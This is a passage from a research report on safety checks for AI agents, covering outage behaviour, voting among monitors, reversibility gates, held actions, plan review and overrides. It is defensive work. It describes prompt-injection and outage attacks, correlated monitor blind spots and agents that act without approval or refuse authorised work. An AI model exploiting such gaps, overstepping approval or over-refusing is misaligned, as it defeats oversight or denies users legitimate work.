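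When the service returns an error or does not answer in time, the agent-side software either refuses the call (the "closed" setting) or runs it and records that no decision was available ("open with alert"). Shaw tested both settings by killing one component 20 seconds into a one-minute run and restarting it 20 seconds later. The table gives totals over five runs for each fault.

| Component killed | Calls refused under "closed" | Calls run with a note under "open with alert" |
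|---|---|---|
| Database | 199 of 2,183 (9.1%) | 62 of 1,888 (3.3%) |
| Decision service | 60 of 1,857 (3.2%) | 41 of 1,770 (2.3%) |
| Cache that holds usage counts | 105 of 2,123 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,989 (3.3%) |

As intended, no call under "closed" ran without a recorded approval, and every call under "open with alert" left a decision or a note. In the runs without a fault, the service allowed all 3,000 calls under "closed", so the 364 refusals in the table were almost certainly false blocks.

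The service defaults to "open with alert", so if a company writes strict rules but never changes this setting, its rules won't be enforced during an outage. The product's documentation recommends "closed" for every role whose rules are meant to be binding.

Waiting for each record also limits speed, because a customer's chain accepts only one record at a time. Across five repetitions, the service made a median of 58.5 decisions a second per customer, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while answering 99% of requests within half a second. At the median rate, a company could run about 290 agents that each make a call every five seconds. Four customers with separate chains together got about three times as many decisions a second as one customer.

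A slow database was nearly as bad as one that had failed. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to every exchange with the database, the service delivered about one decision a second while receiving 30 requests a second. So a check that fails closed can turn a slowdown into an almost complete stop.

The records also do not show what the agent did. In 4,548 cases the decision arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time the agent's software would have given up. Under "closed", the chain would then contain an approval for a call that never ran. This is harmless for an audit of what the company permitted, but someone resuming half-finished work, such as a migration after an outage, cannot rely on the chain to find out which steps ran.

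Shaw built both the system and the test, ran everything on one laptop and introduced one fault at a time. Speeds will differ on other machines, and five runs per fault cannot rule out a rare loss. The main result is still convincing because the system creates the answer only after the record exists.

### The case for failing closed

The accidents above mostly involved services and machines that had to keep running, so they are weak evidence that checks on agents should usually fail open. Many agent actions can be delayed. If a broken check blocks an agent from deleting a colleague's branch, the agent can still delete it tomorrow, but if the check allows the deletion, the colleague's work may be lost permanently. Refusing keeps both options available as long as the situation does not get worse in the meantime.

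The case for failing closed is much stronger when there are attackers, because they can choose when a check fails. With one other check still working and 1 in 1,000 actions dangerous, failing closed was worthwhile only if a missed danger did about 4,900 times as much harm as a false block. That ratio drops to 44 if 1 in 10 actions is dangerous, and to about 5 if an attacker caused the outage and half of the actions during it are dangerous.

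Causing such an outage may not be hard. Each copy of Shaw's service handles at most 64 requests at a time and answers any others with the same error it gives when the database is down. Under the default setting, an attacker who could make agents send enough requests at once might get a dangerous call through unchecked, leaving only a note. Shaw studied accidental faults, so this attack is untested.

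Another reason to fail closed is that agents are poor at stopping themselves. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested seven models in 144 simulated situations involving staff records and computer infrastructure. In 24 of them, the user had supplied everything the agent needed to act safely. In the other 120, something was missing, such as a required detail or the user's approval. With no special instructions, the models stopped in only 51% to 80% of those 120 situations.

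The researchers then tried two remedies: an instruction telling the agent when to pause, and a separate checkpoint that examined each tool call before it ran. The two remedies had quite different results for two of the models.

| | GPT-4o: hazardous actions stopped | GPT-4o: authorised actions completed | Claude Opus 4.6: hazardous actions stopped | Claude Opus 4.6: authorised actions completed |
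|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 53.3% | 79.2% | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| Instruction | 83.3% | 4.2% | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Separate checkpoint | 90.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 79.2% |

GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised actions without the instruction, but only 1 with it, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same instruction improved some other models on both measures, so its effect is hard to predict. The checkpoint stopped between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions for all seven models.

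These results support putting the veto outside the agent, but the percentages are rough. Each authorised action counts for about four percentage points, all 144 situations come from 24 originals, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Claude Opus 4.6 let hazardous actions through but also declined most of the authorised ones, so over-eagerness alone doesn't explain agents' errors.

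Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian partly blame the way developers test agents. Many benchmarks give credit only for finished tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail can score better than one that asks. They cite an observation that in some tests of web agents, an agent that declines to act and one that leaks a user's credit card both score zero.

Their checkpoint also makes refusal less disruptive. It blocks only the next call, lists what is missing, and then has the agent ask the user, make one limited check or hand the decision to a person. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why. This might delay the task by a few minutes instead of ending it. Failing closed makes more sense when a false block does less harm, so a better refusal message can justify a stricter check, but only if somebody is available to answer.

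### Emergency actions approved in advance

A robot cannot always wait for an answer, because standing still may block a corridor or leave a heavy load in the air. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a robot that acts only if two gates agree. One checks whether the action is physically safe, and the other compares it with a mission that the operator has digitally signed. In the paper's example, a hospital robot is delivering medicine to one nurses' station when it reads a notice telling it to go to another. Driving there would be physically safe, but the operator never authorised it.

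In 240 trials, two language models followed a planted instruction 109 times, and the second gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The trials tested planning, not a moving robot, so they show that the gate can detect an unauthorised plan but not what the robot should do after a rejection. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that an attacker can also keep a cautious robot stopped by repeatedly feeding it false warnings.

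One answer is to fail closed except for a short list of emergency actions approved in advance. The signed mission already lists what the robot may do and where, so an operator could add emergency actions such as lowering the load, moving out of a doorway or returning to the last safe position. The robot could then take them without new permission when a gate breaks or blocks the current plan.

This idea predates language models. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Simplex architecture, in which a thoroughly verified controller can take over from a more capable but less verified one. It also notes that robot safety standards require an emergency stop and a way for people to take control. The paper's own design keeps policy checks outside the agent and adds monitoring during the action, a recovery procedure and a human override.

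In 1,000 simulated trials, the design intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed partway through a task, it reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of its recovery attempts succeeded. The guardrails that only checked plans beforehand intercepted about as many unauthorised actions, but they could not detect problems that arose later. Real robots would probably be harder to recover than simulated ones.

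For a software agent, the list might include undoing the last step of a migration, suspending a leaked password and alerting an engineer. Each action should do little harm if the agent takes it by mistake, because an attacker may be able to fake the emergency. If the agent could suspend any password at any time, an attacker could use it to lock out the whole company. Letting the agent suspend only a password it has found in public, and only for an hour, would be much safer.

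The emergency route must also work without the component that has failed. Cloudflare learned this when its login checks locked out its own staff. It has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using them. Without practice, nobody knows whether such a route works. Similarly, the code that brought down Google Cloud had been in place for two weeks before it first ran.

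## How can checks be combined so that they neither freeze an agent nor let danger through?

A company can require more than one objection before it stops an action, or reserve its strictest checks for the few actions that need them. Either change can reduce false blocks compared with the all-must-approve rule, but both have drawbacks.

### Requiring two objections

Suppose three independent checks each block 2% of harmless actions and miss 10% of dangerous ones. If each check holds a veto, one objection stops an action. Under a rule that needs two objections, a false block requires at least two checks to make the same mistake. With a false-block rate *a* and a miss rate *b* for each check, the three together have

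false-block rate = 3a²(1 − a) + a³ and miss rate = 3b²(1 − b) + b³.

| Objections needed to block | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| A single check, for comparison | 2% | 10% |
| One of three | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 27% |

Requiring two objections to block an action produces fewer false blocks and fewer missed dangers than a single check. Compared with giving each of three checks a veto, it cuts false blocks about fiftyfold but misses 28 times as many dangers. Among 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, it makes 576 fewer false blocks and misses 0.27 more dangers, which is about 2,100 false blocks avoided for each extra miss.

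Voting makes sense only for checks that assess the same thing. If three classifiers each estimate whether the user wanted a branch deleted, a majority vote can reasonably settle that question. A data-protection rule assesses something else, so its veto stands even if all three classifiers give a high probability that the user wanted the deletion.

### How industrial plants avoid needless shutdowns

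Oil and chemical plants have automatic systems that close valves or stop equipment when a sensor detects danger, such as excessive pressure. Engineers call a shutdown without real danger a spurious trip. In their lecture slides *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand point out that stopping and restarting a plant strains the equipment and carries its own risks. Some spurious activations are immediately dangerous, such as an airbag inflating while someone is driving.

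Needless trips also reduce trust in a safety system. Ye (2020) warns in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that operators may respond to frequent trips by bypassing the system, temporarily or permanently. The standard IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of needless trips for each safety function. A company could likewise state the highest acceptable rate of false blocks for each check before adding it to an agent.

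A common arrangement is two-out-of-three voting, in which the plant shuts down if at least two of three sensors signal danger. Ye gives formulas for any rule that needs M signals from N identical sensors. They use five quantities:

- λ_D is the rate at which a sensor fails unnoticed, so that it would not signal a real danger;
- T is the time between tests that would reveal such a failure;
- λ_S is the rate at which a sensor signals danger by mistake;
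- D is the average time a faulty sensor is out of order before it is repaired;
- β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause that affects all the sensors at once.

The average chance that the system fails to trip when needed is

N! / [(M − 1)! (N − M + 2)!] × [(1 − β)λ_D T]ᴺ⁻ᴹ⁺¹ + βλ_D T/2,

and the rate of needless trips is

N! / [(M − 1)! (N − M)!] × [(1 − β)λ_S]ᴹ Dᴹ⁻¹ + βλ_S.

The formulas assume that failures are rare. Ye sets β to zero in the first formula when all N sensors must signal, and in the second when one signal is enough, because a single failure is enough to cause the error in those cases. If failures have no shared causes, the formulas for the common arrangements simplify to the following.

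| Signals needed | Chance of failing to trip | Rate of needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | λ_D T/2 | λ_S |
| 1 of 2 | (λ_D T)²/3 | 2λ_S |
| 2 of 2 | λ_D T | 2λ_S² D |
| 2 of 3 | (λ_D T)² | 6λ_S² D |

Suppose each sensor fails unnoticed once in 50 years and gives a false signal once in 10 years. Engineers test the sensors every year and repair a faulty one in three days.

| Signals needed | Fails to trip, no shared causes | Fails to trip, 5% shared | Needless trips, no shared causes | Needless trips, 5% shared |
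|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | one in 10 years | one in 10 years |
| 1 of 2 | 0.013% | 0.062% | one in 5 years | one in 5 years |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 2% | one in 6,100 years | one in 190 years |
| 2 of 3 | 0.04% | 0.086% | one in 2,000 years | one in 180 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is close to the best in every column, but never the best. Even when only a small share of failures have a common cause, they make up most of its remaining risk. The overlap between AI judges is much larger than 5%. In Yang's experiment, two judges missed the same dangerous action in about half of the cases that either one missed alone, so voting among similar judges would help far less than these formulas suggest.

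### When should a single objection prevail?

The answer depends on how likely the action is to be harmless once all the verdicts are in, and on how the harm of a missed danger compares with the cost of a false block. Suppose that *k* of *n* independent checks object and a fraction *r* of all actions is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the action is harmless are

[(1 − r)/r] × [a/(1 − b)]ᵏ × [(1 − a)/b]ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

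Blocking pays if

harm of a missed danger / cost of a false block > those odds.

If five checks have the error rates used above and 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds before any verdict are 999 to 1 that an action is harmless. Each approval multiplies those odds by 0.98/0.1 = 9.8, and each objection divides them by 0.9/0.02 = 45. After four approvals and one objection, the odds are 999 × 9.8⁴ / 45, or about 205,000 to 1, that the action is harmless. A lone objection should therefore stop the action only if a missed danger does more than about 205,000 times as much harm as a false block.

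| Checks that object, out of five | Blocking pays if a missed danger is worse than a false block by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 205,000 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 1.05 |

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the same calculation with a miss rate of 20% instead of 10% gives a threshold of 14,400 for five vetoes.

The result changes if the four approving checks share one blind spot and always reach the same verdict. Their approvals then count as one, the odds fall to 999 × 9.8 / 45, and the threshold drops to about 218. Suppose that deleting the wrong branch destroys 40 hours of a colleague's work and a false block wastes one minute, a ratio of 2,400. With independent checks, the company should let the deletion run despite one objection and block it after two. If the approvals share a blind spot, it should block the deletion after one. To set the rule, the company needs to know how much its checks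 overlap, not just how many there are.

The overlap often comes from checks reading the same evidence. In a payment-approval experiment in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

The threshold also depends on which check rejects the action. With four independent approvals, it is about 1,000 instead of 205,000 if the rejection comes from a precise rule that stops only 1 in 10,000 harmless actions. A veto is therefore easier to justify for a narrow rule than for a classifier that flags harmless actions more often.

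A company could instead send an action to a person whenever only one check objects. With these five checks, that person would have to review 92 of every 1,000 harmless actions, which is a lot of work.

### Keeping a veto in a weighted score

A scoring system adds up weighted marks instead of counting objections. Let wⱼ be the weight of check *j*, W the sum of all the weights and τ the pass mark. If check *j* refuses, its mark is 0 and the others can give at most 1, so the highest score the action can still reach is W − wⱼ. Check *j* therefore holds a veto exactly when

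τ > W − wⱼ.

Applying this to the check with the smallest weight, which is the easiest to override, gives Besanson's condition for a whole stack. In an earlier draft, Besanson claimed that practically any score of this type breaks vetoes. An independent reviewer refuted the claim with an example of three checks, each with a weight of 1, and a pass mark of 2.5. Two perfect marks total only 2, so any single refusal stops the action.

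Because the condition applies to each check separately, a designer can give only some checks a veto. Suppose the data-protection rule has a weight of 3, three classifiers have a weight of 1 each, and the pass mark is 4.5. If the data-protection rule refuses, the score is at most 3 and the action stops. If only one classifier refuses, the score can still reach 5 and the action can run. If two classifiers refuse, the score can reach only 4 and the action stops.

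The drawback is that lukewarm marks can together stop an action that no check rejected. If every check gives 0.7, for example, the score is 4.2 and the action stops. It would be easier to audit a plain rule that blocks an action if the data-protection rule or at least two classifiers flag it. A badly chosen score can also let through actions that should be stopped. In Besanson's simulated purchasing decisions, the worst combination of weights and pass mark let through nearly all the held orders, an average of 13,775 per run.

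### Reserving vetoes for irreversible actions

A missed danger does much less harm if someone can undo the action. This lowers the harm ratio, which weakens the case for letting one check stop the action. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents offer checkpoints and a way to roll back their actions, so that developers don't have to catch every problem before they approve.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) turned this idea into a rule. They sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes, from those that only read to those with irreversible effects. An agent needs approval to call the 172 tools (32%) in the three strictest classes. Unrecognised calls go into the strictest class.

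An action counts as fully reversible only if the system has a complete record of the earlier state, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending an e-mail fails the last condition even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

Deleting a shared branch could meet all three. In git, a branch is only a name that points to a version of the project. If the agent first saves a backup name for the same version, anyone allowed to create branches can restore the deleted one in seconds. A company could require approval for such deletions only when the backup fails.

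The measured savings are disappointing so far. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless benchmark runs, and their gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before every change. The likely reason is that the agent could reverse few of the changes in these runs by itself. The gate covered all 29 attacks, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but it covered the additional 11 only because it treated visits to web pages as possible data leaks. A rule that asked only about the most severe actions would have asked 1,087 times and covered 9 of the attacks.

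Deciding what is reversible also takes judgment. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings, 75 matched the original list and 67 were stricter. This is a poor test of accuracy because the reviewer approved most of the ratings in batches proposed by an AI, which looks like rubber-stamping. In separate experiments with files, restoring a saved copy also erased edits that someone else had made since it was saved. Merging the versions preserved edits to other paragraphs, but the system had to leave overlapping edits for later.

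Blocking every irreversible action outright has a bigger downside. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a check that looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and refuses the action if the score is below 0.8. They tested it with six models on three kinds of customer-service task, and average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On a scale from 0 to 1, four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but one stronger model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

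The scores measure finished tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the losses may reflect greater safety. But customers often want irreversible actions, such as cancelling an order, and a check based only on reversibility will block them even when the request is plain. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the customer to confirm, but they give no comparable results for it.

### Holding an action until there is more evidence

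A check usually has to decide as soon as the agent proposes an action, when a harmless step and the start of an attack may look identical. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe a system that can postpone the decision. The agent works inside a virtual machine, and its effects on the outside world pass through a monitor that does one of three things:

- it refuses an effect that a rule forbids;
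- it releases an effect if trusted sources supplied the important details, such as the recipient, and the destination may receive the data;
- it holds any other effect while the agent carries on.

Held file changes go into a separate copy that only the agent can see. When a message is held, the agent receives a stand-in reply. A person or a second model decides whether to release each held effect before it becomes irreversible.

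Suppose a guide on the web tells an agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the project. Many projects use such scripts legitimately, so Kairos lets the agent install it in the private copy. When the agent next saves a version, the script tries to send out the user's secret key, and a rule blocks it. The second model now has evidence that the script is malicious and discards it, without it ever having been in the real project.

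Hempel and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo.

| Treatment of doubtful effects | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| Refuse them all | 42.7% | about the same as with holding |
| Hold them, then decide | 85.1% | 2.7% |

Holding doubtful effects instead of refusing them doubled the number of finished tasks, with no measurable loss of safety. But the researchers removed the holding and the second model together, so the gain could have come from waiting, the second opinion, or both. A second opinion can help a great deal by itself, as it does in the two-stage classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers also used simulated tools and ran each configuration only once.

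The second model increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 17.7% on harmless runs. The larger drawback was on open-ended tasks under attack, where the agent completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% in published results without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more at 62%, because later steps often needed a result that did not exist yet. The monitor has to decide at once on some effects, such as a request for a web page, because the agent needs the result before it can go on.

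A held action can also become outdated. If a colleague adds work to a branch while its deletion is on hold, an approval based on the branch's earlier state is no longer safe, so the checks have to run again before the agent deletes the branch.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

A person who reviews a whole plan makes one decision instead of dozens and can judge related steps together. In the example of the shop that moves its orders to a new database, the reviewer could see that making the old database read-only is safe only if the shop then switches to the new one.

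People may rubber-stamp the plan. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten people who build software with agents. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed plans through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. That makes sense if the code can be discarded, but the code review comes too late if the plan included deleting something.

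*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) measured trust in plans among 248 people who worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. About half the time, they correctly trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Three of the six original plans were correct, so a person who trusted all of them without reading would have done about as well. Letting people edit the plans increased mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

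Felder and colleagues tried to make plans easier to review. Their tool marks which assumptions the agent has confirmed in the code and which are guesses, highlights unusual decisions and hides routine detail. Reviewers can reject any assumption but don't have to confirm each one, since that would again produce too many prompts. Sixteen developers used both this tool and an ordinary planning mode. With the tool, they reported more control and asked for more changes to what the software should do and how to test it, but they also took longer.

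Approving a plan achieves little if the agent can depart from it. A harness could allow only the steps in the plan and escalate anything else, but in many tasks the right steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. Hempel and colleagues also tested CaMeL, a defence that turns the request into a fixed program and restricts where data may go. Only 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 38.0% of harmless tasks. The data restrictions probably caused some of the failures, so they can't all be attributed to the fixed plan.

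### Limiting escalations and planning for silence

An escalation is worth making only if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the reviewer's time. If *p* is the chance that the action is dangerous, *c* the chance that the reviewer would catch it and *H* the harm, the condition is

p × c × H > time spent on the review.

Suppose a review takes one minute and 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, is worth asking only if a dangerous action would do damage equal to more than about 98 hours of work. For a reviewer who catches 80%, the threshold is about 21 hours. The formula leaves out delays and wrongly rejected actions, which would raise both thresholds. The tiring-reviewer model is another reason to escalate less.

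A company can enforce this with a daily limit, but it needs a rule for requests above the limit. If the checks escalate 100 actions and the reviewer can read 60, the company could rank them by *p* × *H* and send the top 60. Of the other 40, any that the agent has saved a way to undo could run, and the rest could wait. Letting all 40 run would be dangerous, because an attacker could use up the limit with harmless requests and then send a harmful one.

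The same decision arises whenever no answer arrives. In Kairos, a failed or unreadable decision from the second model counts as a refusal, so a fault in that model can't release anything. Zanolini's design also refuses an action if too few checks have approved it by a deadline. A deadline avoids false blocks only if it allows enough time for the slowest honest answer. If 5% of answers arrive too late, the deadline alone blocks 5% of the harmless actions that need an answer, more than the 2% blocked by each check in the earlier examples.

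Refusal is not the right response to silence for every action, so a company could set the rule case by case.

| Action that awaits an answer | What happens at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Delete a branch, with a backup saved | The deletion runs |
| Delete a branch, without a backup | The request expires and the agent does other work |
| Switch the shop to its new database | The agent makes the old database writable again |
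| Suspend a leaked password | The agent suspends it for an hour and alerts an engineer |

The last two rows work only if somebody has approved those responses in advance, as with a robot's emergency actions. Somebody also has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and an attacker who learns them may try to make sure that nobody answers.

### Overrides that leave a record

Even with good planning, a check will sometimes block something urgent. An emergency override lets an authorised person run the action anyway, if they give a reason that somebody reads later. In the leaked password example, an on-call engineer who overrides the check after 15 minutes, instead of leaving the request for 12 hours, reduces the risk of misuse from 46% to 1.3%.

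Parts of this idea already exist in tools for agents. In Waypoint, a tool by Felder and colleagues, an agent that proceeds despite a failed test must record an explicit reason, and it cannot mark criteria reserved for a person as passed. Waghmare and Sufi's system lets a company place a tool in a more lenient class if it documents why, but not for actions that disclose information to outsiders. Neither study measured how well these overrides work.

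Overriding can become a habit, as it has for doctors who dismiss most drug warnings. An override that covers a single action and expires within the hour limits the damage, whereas a general bypass may stay in place long after the emergency. A second person should review each override the next day. If most overrides of a check are justified, the check is too strict and the company should change it.

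That review depends on records that many teams don't keep. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Testing whether the checks still work

Industrial engineers test their sensors regularly because a broken sensor looks just like a working one that has detected nothing. A safety rule can also stop running without anyone noticing. The simplest formula for shutdown systems also applies here. It estimates the fraction of time the rule is out of action as λ_D T/2, where λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. A rule that breaks once in ten years on average would be out of action about 5% of the time if tested yearly, or 0.4% if tested monthly. One simple way to test an automatic check is to submit a forbidden command in an environment where it could do no damage.

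A company can test a reviewer's attention by planting requests with known answers, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The software must never run a planted command, even if the reviewer approves it. Some planted requests should be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

It takes many planted items to show that a reviewer is reliable. If a reviewer catches all 20 dangerous items planted, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 without a miss, that upper limit falls to about 5%. At two a day, 60 items take six working weeks, and a reviewer's attention may change in that time. A company can get an answer sooner by pooling a team's results, but it then learns less about each person.

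Planted items also lower the miss rate they are used to measure, because people miss fewer dangers when dangers are more common. If a reviewer normally sees 100 requests a day, one of them dangerous, adding two planted dangers raises the share of dangerous requests from 1% to almost 3%. The measured miss rate therefore applies only while the company keeps planting items.

Planted requests also have to resemble real dangers. Online studies often include simple attention checks, and *Plan-Then-Execute* excluded everyone who failed one, along with four people whose plans were unusually poor, leaving 248 of 347 recruits. Such checks show whether someone is reading at all. A reviewer could pass them all and still approve a dangerous deletion that looks routine, so a company should base its planted requests on mistakes its own agents have made. If reviewers miss too many, the company can send them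 fewer requests or put more information in each one, then test again.
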